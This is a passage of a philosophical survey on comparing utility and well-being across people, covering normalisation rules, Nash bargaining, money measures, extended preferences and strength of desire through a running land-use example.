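Hausman's scale covers everything a person has thought of, not just the options in front of the council. The score of 1.1 to 1 therefore holds only if the reserve is the best thing Ada has thought of. If she then thinks of a national park that would be ten times as good by her own preferences over gambles, all her other numbers fall to a tenth of what they were, and the hall wins by 1.01 to 0.1.

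Hausman thought this sort of verdict unacceptable. Under the zero-one rule, people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off than others in the same circumstances, and people who are good at imagining misery come out better off. The rule also has strange results across species. If a snail has a bounded set of preferences over gambles, its move from worst to best counts for as much as any person's. Sen, Rawls, James Griffin and Peter Hammond had all raised objections to the rule. Hausman shared many of their intuitions but blamed the preference-satisfaction theory of well-being. He argued that two people at the top of their rankings have equally satisfied preferences but may not be equally well off, so well-being can't be preference satisfaction. He thought this also held, though less obviously, for theories that count only rational and informed preferences.

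In *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* (1996), a critical note with the same title as the Hausman article it answers, Weintraub argues that Hausman fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only option. Weintraub also argues that Hausman's last premise, if true, would undermine other plausible conceptions of the good.

The second objection looks serious. Hedonists have to compare the intensity of Ada's pleasures with that of Ben's, and list theorists have to weigh one person's friendships against another's health. If every theory that fails to yield acceptable comparisons is false, few theories may be left. Hausman could answer that hedonists find some comparisons hard, while the preference theory gives definite answers that are wrong. But it gives those answers only if his first premise is true, and that premise holds only if the satisfaction of a person's preferences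 depends only on where an outcome falls between the top and bottom of their ranking. Anyone who thinks one person can want things more strongly than another will deny that.

### Variance and "equal say"

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also deny that the zero-one rule is the only possibility. They write mainly about people who are unsure which moral theory is true and need to weigh the theories against each other, a problem with the same mathematical form. The zero-one rule gives everyone's utilities the same range, but range is only one measure of spread. To show that the rule is arbitrary, Sen pointed out that one could just as well equalise the distance from the worst option to the average, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested the distance from the average to the best. Cotton-Barratt and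 colleagues add three more candidates, of which they prefer variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

Each rule sets the weight of Ada's original numbers relative to Ben's. The reserve wins if that weight is above about 1.11. The table treats the council's four options as equally important.

| What the rule makes equal | Ada's weight relative to Ben's | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (zero-one rule) | 1 | Hall |
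| Best minus average | 0.69 | Hall |
| Average minus worst | 1.82 | Reserve |
| Variance | 1.19 | Reserve |
| Average distance from the median | 1.82 | Reserve |
| Average distance between two options | 1.29 | Reserve |

Equalising variance means dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which is about 0.42 for Ada and 0.5 for Ben. The reserve then scores about 2.38 and the hall about 2.24.

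Sen and Sepielli would say the table proves their point. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think a principle of "equal say" can separate the good rules from the bad ones. Under this principle, a normalisation should give everyone the same influence over decisions, whatever they value.

They first use it to reject the second and third rules in the table. Ada has one outstanding option and three that are poor or nearly so. Someone with the reverse of her preferences would have one terrible option and three good ones. There seems to be no reason for either of them to have more influence than the other, but equalising "average minus worst" gives Ada more, and equalising "best minus average" gives her less.

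The zero-one rule treats those two people alike, but it ignores everything between the ends of the scale. Ben divides the options into two good ones and two bad ones, so his whole range is at stake in four of the six possible pairs, compared with only two for Ada. The rule therefore favours people like Ben, and the effect can be extreme. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent sure of an absolute ban on lying. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad according to the ban as ten billion lives of agony are according to utilitarianism. Under the rule, then, Sophie shouldn't lie even to a murderer who comes to her door looking for her family.

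Two more formal arguments support variance. The first starts from a flat utility function, which gives every option the same number and so doesn't influence any decision. The further someone's function is from flat, the more it influences decisions. Ada's four utilities can be treated as a point in four-dimensional space, (1, 0.1, 0, 0), which is about 0.84 from the nearest flat point. Ben's point is exactly 1 from the nearest flat point. These distances are proportional to the standard deviations, so giving Ada and Ben equal influence in this sense means giving them equal variance. The argument assumes ordinary straight-line distance. With two other well-known measures of distance, it instead supports the zero-one rule or the rule based on distance from the median.

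The second argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that someone's vote decides the result. Equalising that chance leads to the last rule in the table. But people also care how much they gain when their vote is decisive, and accounting for this leads back to variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance is the best rule of this type, because it does well in both arguments under the assumptions they find most natural.

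Variance normalisation adds a principle of fairness to the preferences, but the council officer wanted to know whose loss was greater. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes a normalisation might serve. It might describe how utilities really compare, correct the real comparison so that nobody with enormously strong preferences dominates everyone else, or supply a workable scale where no real comparison exists. They hold that equal say clearly matters for the second and third purposes, but they disagree among themselves about the first. Hausman would challenge them on the first purpose. Under their rule, going from worst to best is a gain of 2.38 for Ada and only 2 for Ben. If both start with no satisfaction and end with complete satisfaction, he would ask what Ada has gained that Ben hasn't.

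### Which options belong on the scale

Suppose the council drops the stadium, which was never going to win because the hall is at least as good for both Ada and Ben. Dropping it still changes the winner. The standard deviations become about 0.45 for Ada and 0.47 for Ben, and with equal variance the hall now beats the reserve by 2.34 to 2.22.

This happens because the calculation used only the options in the decision at hand. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this a narrow normalisation. With just two options, every narrow rule in the table gives the same result, because there is only one difference to equalise. Each person who isn't indifferent gets one equal vote, so the officer would find a tie between Ruth's meadow and Omar's football pitch however much either of them cared.

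Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every narrow statistical rule also produces cycles. One can see how by adding a third person. Suppose three residents rank the options as follows:

- reserve, hall, stadium
- hall, stadium, reserve
- stadium, reserve, hall

The reserve beats the hall by two votes to one, the hall beats the stadium by the same margin, and the stadium beats the reserve. A council that applied the rule to one pair after another could cycle through the three options forever.

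They regard this as a reason to reject narrow rules, though perhaps not a decisive one. They think a more important reason is that narrow rules make every decision equally high-stakes for everyone. They recommend a broad normalisation, which fixes each agent's scale once, across all the decisions that might come up. Ada could then have a great deal at stake over the land and very little over bus timetables.

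But a broad rule needs a list of possible decisions and a weight for each. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the probabilities the decision-maker would assign before having any evidence. Comparisons between people would then require a single set of probabilities for everybody, but they reply that combining people's preferences over gambles already requires this. They concede that a broad rule is hard to use, because one rarely knows where an option lies among all possible options. They consider this a minor problem because they are looking for a criterion of the right choice rather than a practical procedure, but it would matter to the officer, who has to decide about the land.

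### Nash bargaining

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a method that doesn't require comparing people's utilities. It starts from a fallback, the outcome if Ada and Ben don't reach an agreement. For each possible agreement, one multiplies Ada's gain in utility over the fallback by Ben's. The solution is the agreement with the highest product.

Suppose that the fallback is nothing and that the council is willing to decide by lottery. If the reserve has a chance *q* and the hall has the rest, Ada's gain is 0.1 + 0.9q and Ben's is 1 − q. The product is

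(0.1 + 0.9q)(1 − q),

which is highest when *q* is 4/9. So the reserve gets a 4/9 chance and the hall gets 5/9. Multiplying all of Ada's numbers by 10 makes every product ten times larger and leaves the best lottery where it was. Adding 5 to all her numbers also raises the fallback by 5, so her gains stay the same.

Nash proved that only his solution meets four conditions. The solution must be efficient, it must not change when anyone's utilities are rescaled, it must give equal utility to people in symmetrical positions, and it must not change when an unchosen option is removed. By the last condition, the council can delete the stadium without changing the result. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky later replaced that condition with another, and their solution gives each person the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. Under their solution, the reserve would have a chance of 9/19, or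 about 47 per cent.

The Nash solution doesn't show who gains more, because Ada's expected gain of 0.5 and Ben's of about 0.56 are still on separate scales. In List's terms, the method needs a zero for each person but no shared unit.

The result depends heavily on where the zero is set. If the town will build the stadium unless Ada and Ben agree on something else, Ben already has the most he can get, and the only agreement that helps Ada without hurting him is the hall. If the land is already a nature reserve, Ada has nothing to gain and it will stay a reserve. Ada's and Ben's preferences are the same in all three cases. For real negotiators, the fallback is what happens if talks break down, and someone who can live with a breakdown has an advantage. An officer who wants to be fair can't simply accept that advantage. Nash's method lets her avoid judging how much Ada's gains matter compared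 with Ben's, but she has to judge which fallback is the right starting point.

### Money

Money seems like an easier common unit. If Ben would pay £500 to have the hall instead of the reserve and Ada would pay £300 for the opposite, the hall is better by £200 on this measure. Comparing utilities this way relies on the second kind of assumption in List's account, a fixed connection between utility and something observable.

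Using money as the common scale assumes that a pound is worth the same to everyone. Greaves and Lederman object that cost-benefit tests of this kind in effect compare people's well-being, because they rely on the highly implausible hypothesis that one more dollar makes the same difference to everyone's well-being, rich or poor. If a pound matters twice as much to Ada as to Ben, her £300 represents more well-being than his £500.

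The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that willingness to pay would be the best measure of welfare in a world that differs from ours. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2007) describe its inhabitants as well informed, self-interested and equally wealthy, with no wish except to accumulate consumer goods. They find much wrong with this as a picture of real people. Even equal wealth might not be enough to make willingness to pay a fair comparison of welfare, because two people with the same savings can differ in how much another pound would do for them, for example if one has to pay for a wheelchair.

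Economists have a more refined version called money-metric utility. It measures how well off someone is by how much money they would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as satisfied as they are now. Paul Samuelson, who helped develop the idea, called adding up these amounts a "perversion" and told his readers to resist the temptation. A recent theory of common units explains precisely what can go wrong.

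### Virtual commodities

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, start from the one case in which money clearly works. Suppose everyone's utility goes up by exactly *t* whenever they receive *t* more units of some good, however much they already have. Then that good is a common unit, external to all of them, that can measure their utilities. Caradonna and Raines ask what else could serve as a common unit when no ordinary good does.

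Their answer is a virtual commodity, a systematic way of changing the state of the world by any chosen amount. Let φₜ(x) be the state that results from applying *t* units of the change to state *x*. Applying zero units has to leave everything as it was, and applying two units and then three has to be the same as applying five. One virtual commodity hands out pounds, for example. Another increases everything in a shopping basket by the same percentage, and another moves probability from bad outcomes to good ones. The definition doesn't mention anybody's preferences. A virtual commodity is a unit for someone's utility function *u* if

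u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state and every feasible amount. Several people's utilities are comparable if one virtual commodity is a unit for all of them. This makes their gains and losses comparable but not their levels, because anyone's utilities can still go up or down by a constant.

Every utility function in their framework has a unit of this kind, but different people's functions may not share one. Caradonna and Raines prove that, under a mild regularity condition, a common unit exists exactly when every state allows some small change that would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. If two people have the same preferences but one's utility is, say, the cube of the other's, their utilities have no common unit. If people's interests are completely opposed, no choice of utility functions will give them one. This would be true of Ruth and Omar if only the amount of the field kept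 as meadow could vary, because Ruth would oppose every change Omar wanted.

Caradonna and Raines show that when a common unit exists, a planner has to add up the utilities if she relies only on comparisons of gains and losses, treats everyone alike and otherwise accepts conditions like Arrow's. Earlier versions of this result assumed that units were comparable, but Caradonna and Raines use the virtual commodity to explain why they are.

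Ada and Ben are less opposed than Ruth and Omar, because neither would rather have nothing than one of the other options. Moving probability from nothing to the hall helps both. If that is the unit, going from nothing to the hall must count as the same gain for each of them, so Ada's numbers must be multiplied by 10, and the reserve wins by 10 to 2. This multiplication was an arbitrary change of notation in the previous calculations, but here it follows from measuring everything in chances of a concert hall. The unit could equally be a move of probability from nothing to a mixture of the reserve and the hall. If the mixture contains nine parts of reserve to ten of hall, both people's original numbers rise at the same rate, so the numbers keep their equal ranges and the hall wins by 1.1 to 1.

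Caradonna and Raines use such examples to connect three methods that economists had justified separately. They consider lotteries over sums of money, where everyone prefers larger sums. If the unit is a shift of a fixed amount of probability in a direction that everyone welcomes, the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the direction determines the weights. If the shift is from the smallest prize to the largest, everyone's utilities have the same range and the result is relative utilitarianism.

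The Nash product comes from a proportional unit, which multiplies everyone's chance of getting anything other than the worst prize by the same factor. This multiplies each person's expected utility, measured from the worst prize, by that factor, which adds a fixed amount to its logarithm. The comparable utilities are therefore these logarithms, and maximizing their sum is the same as maximizing the product of the expected utilities. If the worst outcome is getting nothing, Ada and Ben again get the 4/9 and 5/9 lottery.

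Caradonna and Raines also prove that, if people's preferences are varied enough, these methods and certain blends of them are the only ones with a common unit. They take this as an answer to the complaint that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are an arbitrary choice. It is only a partial answer, because although most other ways of stretching the numbers have no common unit, Sen and Weymark could still ask why equal amounts of the unit should be equal amounts of well-being. Caradonna and Raines claim only that a planner who treats them as equal is being consistent, and they accept that choosing between several possible units may require a moral judgement.

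Even consistency can be hard to achieve with money. In one example, a government is choosing between two taxes on three households, both raising the same revenue. Adding up the households' money-metric utilities at the same reference prices favours the second tax, with a total loss of 1.31 against 1.55. Those utilities have no common unit, but their logarithms share one, a proportional increase in everything a household consumes. In that unit the first tax is better, with a loss of 0.65 against 0.88. This seems a fair criticism of the money-metric sum, though the alternative also makes an assumption, that 1 per cent more consumption is the same gain for a rich household as for a poor one.

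### Counting the outcomes that are no better

Hausman dismissed the idea of comparing people's utilities by counting the alternatives each person ranks below a given option. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, revive the idea for disputes between two parties, but they measure the size of the set of alternatives instead of counting them. Their example is the feud between Julius Caesar and his fellow consul Bibulus. Each consul's utility for a policy is the share of all possible policies that he thinks are no better than it. If a policy has a utility of 0.8 for Caesar, he thinks it is at least as good as 80 per cent of the possible policies. The compromise is the policy that makes the less satisfied consul's utility as high as possible.

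They also designed a procedure for reaching it, the "multimatum". Caesar proposes a set of policies. Bibulus either picks one or counters with a set at least as large, from which Caesar must choose. If Caesar offers only a few policies that suit him, Bibulus can counter with an equally small set that suits Bibulus, so Caesar does better to be generous. Echenique and Núñez prove that, under modest conditions, two rational opponents who know each other's preferences always reach a compromise of this kind. The Senate can enforce the procedure without knowing what either consul wants.

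For Ada and Ben, the possible outcomes could be all the lotteries over the council's four options. If all lotteries are weighted equally, the compromise gives the reserve a chance of about 33 per cent and the hall about 67 per cent. Ada and Ben each find this at least as good as roughly three-quarters of the lotteries. But if the council removes the stadium from the options, the reserve's chance rises to about 49 per cent, even though the original compromise gave the stadium no chance.

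The rule adds a measure of how large each set of outcomes is, and Hausman's objection to counting also applies to this measure. Echenique and Núñez acknowledge that they haven't solved the ethical problem of comparing people. They offer a pragmatic proposal, similar to the common practice of judging a school admissions system by how many children get their first or second choice. They also prove that, with a suitable measure, the compromise can be any efficient outcome that gives neither party their absolute favourite. The council could therefore justify any lottery that gave both the reserve and the hall some chance.

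## Preferences about living another person's life

Every rule for putting Ada and Ben on one scale adds something that their preferences about the land don't contain. But people also have preferences about whose life to live, and some economists have hoped to find a common scale in those. Greaves and Lederman point out that "John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus" is perfectly good English. An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another, where being a person includes having their tastes.

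In their example, Makena and Laurence are in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. These ordinary preferences don't show which of them would be better off, or who would gain more from getting the dish they prefer. But Makena can also rank four possible lives, in which she is either herself or Laurence, has that person's tastes, and eats either meat or fish. Suppose we assign these lives the following utilities, based on how she would choose among gambles over them.

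| Life | Utility on Makena's scale |
|---|---|
| Being Laurence and eating fish | 1 |
| Being Makena and eating meat | 0.8 |
| Being Makena and eating fish | 0.5 |
| Being Laurence and eating meat | 0 |

The order alone gives level comparisons. By this ranking, Laurence with fish is better off than Makena with meat. The spacing gives unit comparisons, since Laurence gains 1 from getting the preferred dish and Makena gains 0.3. Unlike Ada's and Ben's numbers, these are all on one person's scale, so multiplying them by 10 makes the gains 10 and 3, and Laurence's is still larger. Makena would therefore prefer an even chance of being either diner with fish to an even chance of being either diner with meat.

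Sen and Weymark could still doubt that these utilities measure amounts of well-being. Even if the utilities do measure it, the table contains only Makena's opinion, and Laurence's may differ.

### Whether anyone can prefer to be someone else

Makena knows she can't be Laurence, so it isn't obvious what she is ranking. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, illustrates the difficulty with Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980 who has to compare a life Cleopatra might have led with one Shakespeare might have led. Sue could have been rich or a playwright, but plausibly she couldn't have been born in the first century BC. If she leaves out everything that couldn't have been true of her, she is no longer comparing Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's.

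Sue could instead imagine each life from the inside, as an actor does. Adler objects that she would then be choosing between fictions, and people want different things from fiction than from their own lives. Sue might prefer a story about an addict who dies just after resolving to quit over one about a contented accountant, and still much prefer the accountant's life for herself.

Greaves and Lederman think extended preferences make sense anyway. They borrow a case from the philosopher David Lewis, in which a madman called Heimson believes that he is David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson isn't Hume and still be wrong about which person in the world he himself is. Preferences can have the same form if their objects are pairs, each consisting of a complete way the world might be and one person in it. Makena then compares Laurence's place in one possible world with her own place in another,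 and neither pair involves the absurdity of Makena being Laurence. She can prefer Laurence's place while knowing who she is, since people often prefer what they know to be false, as a sick person prefers to be well.

This seems enough to show that extended preferences are coherent, but it doesn't remove Adler's worry that they may be a poor guide to how well off anyone is.

### Harsanyi, Arrow and the causes of taste

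Harsanyi thought people compare one another's well-being by "imaginative empathy". They imagine having another person's position in life, along with that person's education, values and tastes, and ask whether they would prefer this to some other combination. Arrow had earlier rejected such comparisons, but he later explored a similar idea under the name "extended sympathy". For example, a rich person can ask whether it is better to be herself in her situation or a poor person in his, and she will probably find the question easy.

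Harsanyi and Arrow both believed that everyone would rank the lives the same way if the descriptions were full enough. Suppose one person prefers a life of adventure with a taste for adventure, and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi argued that something in their genes or upbringing must explain the difference, and that they would agree if the descriptions included those causes too. Arrow likewise wanted to count as goods "not only the wine but the ability to enjoy and discriminate". He thought that, given a complete list of such goods, everyone should have the same utility function. The theorist could then simply identify the shared ranking with the facts about who is better off than whom.

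Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what people have preferences about with what gives them those preferences. He begins with someone whose preferences between comfort, *c*, and excitement, *e*, depend on age, *t*. The utility function might be

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

If this person has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, *U* is higher at the age of 75 than at 25. It would be a mistake to conclude that the person would like to be old. Dividing *U* by t/100 gives

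V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e,

which represents exactly the same preferences at every age. But with the same comfort and excitement, *V* is much lower at 75 than at 25. The formulas disagree about age because neither contains any preference about age. Each contains many rankings of comfort and excitement, one for every age, and no information about how a position in one ranking compares with a position in another.

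Harsanyi's shared utility function has the same defect on a larger scale. If psychologists knew all the causes of people's preferences, they could write one function that was correct for everyone, but it would contain a different ranking of lives for each set of causes. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because academics have some chance of adding to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Adding the causes of each person's tastes to the descriptions of the two lives won't make Broome and the adviser agree, because Broome's career still causes him to value knowledge as he compares them.

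Harsanyi and Arrow also seem to rely on a different argument. If Makena took on all of Laurence's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would be left. That life would therefore be exactly as good for her as it is for Laurence, and equally good for anyone else who took it on. So if people prefer what is better for them, they must all rank such lives the same way.

Broome accepts everything except the assumption that people prefer what is better for them. If it is true because getting what one prefers makes a life better, then Laurence would be better off than some third person just because Makena preferred his life, which is hard to believe. It could instead be true because people are good judges of what is better for them, but then only rational and well-informed preferences have to agree, and Broome doubts that even these do. He sees no irrationality or ignorance in either the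 academic or the adviser. They weigh goods differently, and he doubts that there is a fact about whose life is better.

Ordinalists hold that information about people's well-being can come only from their preferences. In *Extended preferences* (Broome 1998), Broome argues that this view is incompatible with comparing people's well-being, and that ordinalism must therefore be false. Hausman used the zero-one rule to argue similarly against the theory that well-being is preference satisfaction.

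### Adler's sympathetic spectators

Adler accepts that extended preferences can differ, but thinks they can still support comparisons if nobody has to imagine being anyone else. He also drops that exercise because people can want to be someone for reasons unconnected with well-being. Someone who believes that criminals deserve punishment might prefer, on moral grounds, to be a criminal who goes to prison rather than one who escapes, but this preference doesn't make the prisoner better off.

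He therefore replaces empathy, which involves taking up another person's perspective, with sympathy, which involves caring about that person. Suppose Sue Dean cares only about Cleopatra. She can then ask whether she would prefer Cleopatra to die of a snakebite after losing the battle of Actium or to spend the rest of her life as a Roman prisoner. Sue's date of birth doesn't matter, and caring only about Cleopatra excludes the moral and aesthetic preferences that caused problems earlier.

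This works for comparing two possible lives of one person. But to compare Cleopatra with Shakespeare, Sue would have to care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time, which is impossible. When the lives belong to different people, Adler instead asks her to judge who is better off.

An account of well-being that relies on people's judgements about well-being looks circular. Adler replies that the circle is harmless and compares well-being to colour. Something is red if it looks red to normal observers, and that account is useful even though it mentions looking red. Greaves and Lederman object that he has given up the original aim, since a belief that Cleopatra was better off isn't a preference. This objection seems right if the aim was a formal currency. People may well be able to tell that a man sleeping in a doorway is worse off than a passing commuter without a theory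 of well-being. But they are then using some idea of what is good for people, which a formal notion was supposed to make unnecessary.

Sympathy can also be paternalistic. Someone who cares about a friend may prefer that the friend live healthily, even if the friend would rather have an enjoyable but unhealthy life. Adler leaves open whether a good theory should forbid this, but Greaves and Lederman think a preference-satisfaction theory must forbid it.

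### Greaves and Lederman's trilemma

Greaves and Lederman argue that anyone who bases comparisons on extended preferences faces three bad options. They consider only self-interested, consistent and well-informed preferences, and they grant for the sake of argument that different people's rankings can be combined in some way.

**Overriding people's preferences about their own lives.** Olga would rather be an academic than a banker, and Neil would rather be a banker than an academic. Suppose that Olga would be the more gifted banker and Neil the more gifted academic, and that both of them think it better, in either career, to be the more gifted person. Four comparisons then seem to follow:

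- Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it.
- Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because both of them would rather be her.
- Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it.
- Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because both of them would rather be him.

These comparisons are circular, so at least one must be false. A theorist who respects the preferences that Olga and Neil share must therefore override what one of them prefers for their own life. But the central claim of a preference-satisfaction theory is that Neil's life goes better for him when he gets what he prefers.

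The circle arises because Olga values scholarship so highly that she would rather be Neil the academic than Neil the banker, even with Neil's taste for banking. Harsanyi ruled out such cases with a principle of acceptance, which requires everyone to agree with Neil about Neil's possible lives. He compared it to consumer sovereignty, the idea that people's interests depend on their own preferences. But respecting people's choices doesn't require sharing their preferences. In another of Greaves and Lederman's examples, Quinn thinks it entirely right for Petra to order whatever she likes, but he would rather be Petra eating fish than Petra eating meat, even if he had her preference for meat.

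**Leaving most comparisons undefined.** A theorist might revive Harsanyi's principle by requiring more of rational people. A fully informed person would know who is better off than whom, and it seems irrational to prefer one life while thinking another at least as good. So rational preferences never contradict the facts about well-being. If those facts also follow Neil's preferences about his own life, Olga can't rationally disagree with him about it, and the circle disappears.

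But the lives being compared may belong to different people, such as Olga, an academic, and Neil, a banker. For Olga's life to be better, every rational and informed person would have to rank it at least as high as Neil's. If some of these people rank his life higher and others rank hers higher, neither life is better, and the two aren't equally good either. That may be acceptable for Olga and Neil, but it is much less acceptable if one person in a whole country thinks education is bad, and an educated person is therefore no better off than an otherwise similar person without schooling. In any sizable population, someone will probably disagree with the others about almost any pair of lives.

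Adler provisionally favours a rule with a similar effect, on which one person is at least as well off as another only if every spectator ranks them that way. He suggests that disagreement among well-informed spectators might mean there is no fact about who is better off. This is plausible for Cleopatra and Shakespeare. But Greaves and Lederman started from the observation that some comparisons are obvious, such as that Queen Victoria was better off than the average Roman slave. Under Adler's rule, even that comparison would fail to hold if one eccentric spectator with coherent preferences disagreed.

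The remaining option is to require rational preferences to match the facts about well-being exactly, which makes well-being depend on itself. Everyone's rational extended preferences are then the same, as Harsanyi thought, and at least one of Olga and Neil is irrational.

This restores the comparisons, but Greaves and Lederman find the resulting theory very odd. Normally one could look at Robert and his circumstances to work out what he would prefer if he were rational and well informed. Under this theory, his rational preferences also have to agree with Sarah's, so they might have been different if Sarah had never existed, even if he cares nothing about her. The agreed preferences might also be far from anything that Robert values now.

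The theory is also circular. On this theory, one life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, and defining rational people partly as those with true beliefs about arithmetic. A hedonist could break the circle by saying that the better life is the more pleasant one, but a theorist who wants a formal notion of value can't.

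The third option at least gives consistent comparisons, and Greaves and Lederman allow that it may be the best available. But it removes most of the original appeal of extended preferences, which was that they seemed to be ordinary facts about people's minds.

### How differing preferences bring back Arrow's problem

The trilemma took for granted a method of combining different people's extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that finding one is itself hard, for reasons close to those behind Arrow's theorem. Here the task is to turn people's extended preferences into a ranking of lives by well-being, instead of a ranking of options for society. It seems that any acceptable method should meet four conditions:

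- If everyone would rather live one life than another, the first life is better.
- How two lives compare depends only on people's preferences between those two.
- If one life is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
- The method treats everyone alike. Annie's preferences may have extra weight in comparisons among Annie's own possible lives, but only if Ben's have the same extra weight for his.

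Arrow also required the final ranking to be complete, so that any two options are comparable. That is too strong a requirement for well-being, since some pairs of lives may not be comparable. Greaves and Lederman prove that without it, any method that meets the four conditions gives every person a veto if people's rational preferences could vary widely enough. This means that life A isn't better than life B if even one person would rather live B, whereas Arrow's theorem makes one person a dictator. Greaves and Lederman call their result the Spinelessness Theorem.

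Using utilities instead of rankings doesn't help as long as the second condition holds. Makena's four numbers are all on one scale, but Laurence's four are on another. This is the same problem as with Ada and Ben, except that the numbers now measure opinions about how lives compare.

Greaves and Lederman think the best escape is to give up the second condition. One method that violates it is the Borda rule, which gives each life points according to its position in each person's ranking and adds up the points. But a theorist willing to rely on positions could have used those in people's ordinary preferences, without needing extended ones. Greaves and Lederman see more promise in something like the Kemeny–Young rule, which selects the overall ranking that reverses the fewest individual preferences. If 99 people would rather be Queen Victoria than a Roman slave and one would rather be the slave,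 putting Victoria higher reverses one preference and putting the slave higher reverses 99, so the one eccentric can no longer veto ranking Victoria higher. To provide unit comparisons, the rule would need a version that works with utilities.

Even if someone devised such a version, Broome's complaint would apply. He found it hard to believe that one person could be better off than another because of a stranger's preference, and it isn't much easier to believe when there are many strangers. If enough townspeople changed their minds about which life they would rather live, Ada could go from being better off than Ben to worse off, though nothing about either of them had changed.

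### Rawls on bare persons

Rawls (1982), in *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, objects to the shared ranking on moral grounds. He calls it a shared highest-order preference because it ranks whole situations, including people's aims and characters as well as their possessions. Suppose that in Ruth and Omar's town, someone who loves football ranks above someone who loves skylarks, because pitches are plentiful and meadows are scarce. If Ruth shares this ranking, she would rather be the football lover, with the football lover's tastes, and she should change her own tastes to match if she could. Her love of skylarks becomes an adjustable feature of her situation, like her income.

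Rawls calls people who think this way "bare persons". They will give up any attachment or loyalty if doing so promises them a higher place in the ranking, so they have no aims of their own. Arrow had a similar worry about his own proposal, that reducing people to lists of qualities would deny their individuality. Rawls thinks only a hedonist can make psychological sense of such people, by saying that they seek the most agreeable feeling. He expects people's aims in a free society to be too different for any shared ranking. One group might love contemplation and the care of nature, another risk and rivalry, and each might look down on the other's way of life.

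His objection seems to apply to Harsanyi's and Arrow's proposals, and to any theory on which all rational people must have the same extended preferences. It doesn't apply to formal notions of value in general. The zero-one rule and variance normalisation take Ruth's love of skylarks as given and don't require anyone to rank her life against Omar's. The objection doesn't even apply to extended preferences if they can differ between people, as Broome and Adler think they do. Olga would refuse to swap her life for Neil's because she has aims of her own.

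Rawls also argues more broadly in the essay that comparing people for purposes of justice is mainly a moral and practical problem, and that utilitarians are wrong to treat people first of all as having capacities for satisfaction. This would count against using any measure of preference satisfaction to decide what a just society owes its members. But someone could agree with him about justice and still want to know whether Ruth or Omar would lose more.

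Harsanyi's defenders could also reply that a ranking of how well off people are need not determine how anyone should live. Ruth could agree that football lovers in her town are better off and still not want to become one, because she cares more about the skylarks than about her own well-being. This reply works if the shared ranking covers only self-interested preferences. But the ranking then leaves out Ruth's wish to protect the birds for their own sake, which was a large part of what the council officer was trying to weigh.

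## Whether strength of desire can be compared directly

Extended preferences were a roundabout way to find out whether Laurence wants his fish more than Makena wants her meat. Most people would take that question literally and assume that each desire has a certain strength, and that one may be stronger than the other.

Pruss (2025), in *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, gives a simple case in which preferences leave out strength of desire. Two people can each have a brownie or ice cream, and both prefer the brownie. Each would also choose whichever of two gambles between the desserts gave the higher chance of a brownie. Their preferences match completely, but one may care a great deal which dessert she gets while the other barely minds. If there is one brownie and one ice cream, a utilitarian would give the brownie to the person who cares more. Normalising their utilities over these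 two options would produce a tie, as it did for Ruth and Omar.

Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, defends desire theories of well-being by separating them from preference theories. A preference relates two options, but a person can want a brownie, more or less strongly, without comparing it to anything else. Barrett argues that comparing preference satisfaction between people raises a serious conceptual problem that doesn't arise for desire satisfaction. He rejects the existing solutions for preferences because none explains how to make the comparisons objectively. He thinks we can objectively compare people's desires in a limited range of cases, and is optimistic that more research can extend that range.

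The argument depends on what strength of desire is, and Barrett (2025) describes two views in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*. Economists tend to treat talk of strength as shorthand for preferences over gambles. On this view, moving from preferences to desires gains nothing, because strengths have the same arbitrary unit as utilities. Philosophers more often think strength is psychologically basic, and Barrett agrees with them.

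Pruss is less hopeful. He accepts that desires contain more than preferences do, but the extra part doesn't show up in choices. It seems to require a "mental intensity of desire", and he doubts that such intensities can be put into numbers.

Even basic strengths might be comparable only within one mind. Desires have a natural zero, since one can want something, be averse to it or not care, but a zero doesn't fix a unit. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, likens Barrett's approach to one that compares only ratios. From such ratios we might learn that one child wants orange juice three times as much as water and that her brother wants it only twice as much. A utilitarian with one glass of orange juice to give would still not know which child wants it more.

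### People who gain or lose desires

Van der Deijl and Brouwer agree with Barrett that desires avoid the conceptual problem. But they argue that desire theorists still have no plausible way to work out how well off someone is from that person's many desires, at least when people gain or lose desires.

According to Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, most or all desire theorists would agree that satisfying a stronger desire does more good and frustrating it does more harm. That leaves open whether well-being depends on the total amount of satisfaction or on the proportion of a person's desires that are satisfied. Suppose a rich man who picks up new wants quickly has fifty strong desires, a woman with a calm routine has ten equally strong ones, and both get everything they want. If the total is what matters, he is five times as well off as she is, which is hard to believe, whereas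 they are equally well off if the proportion matters.

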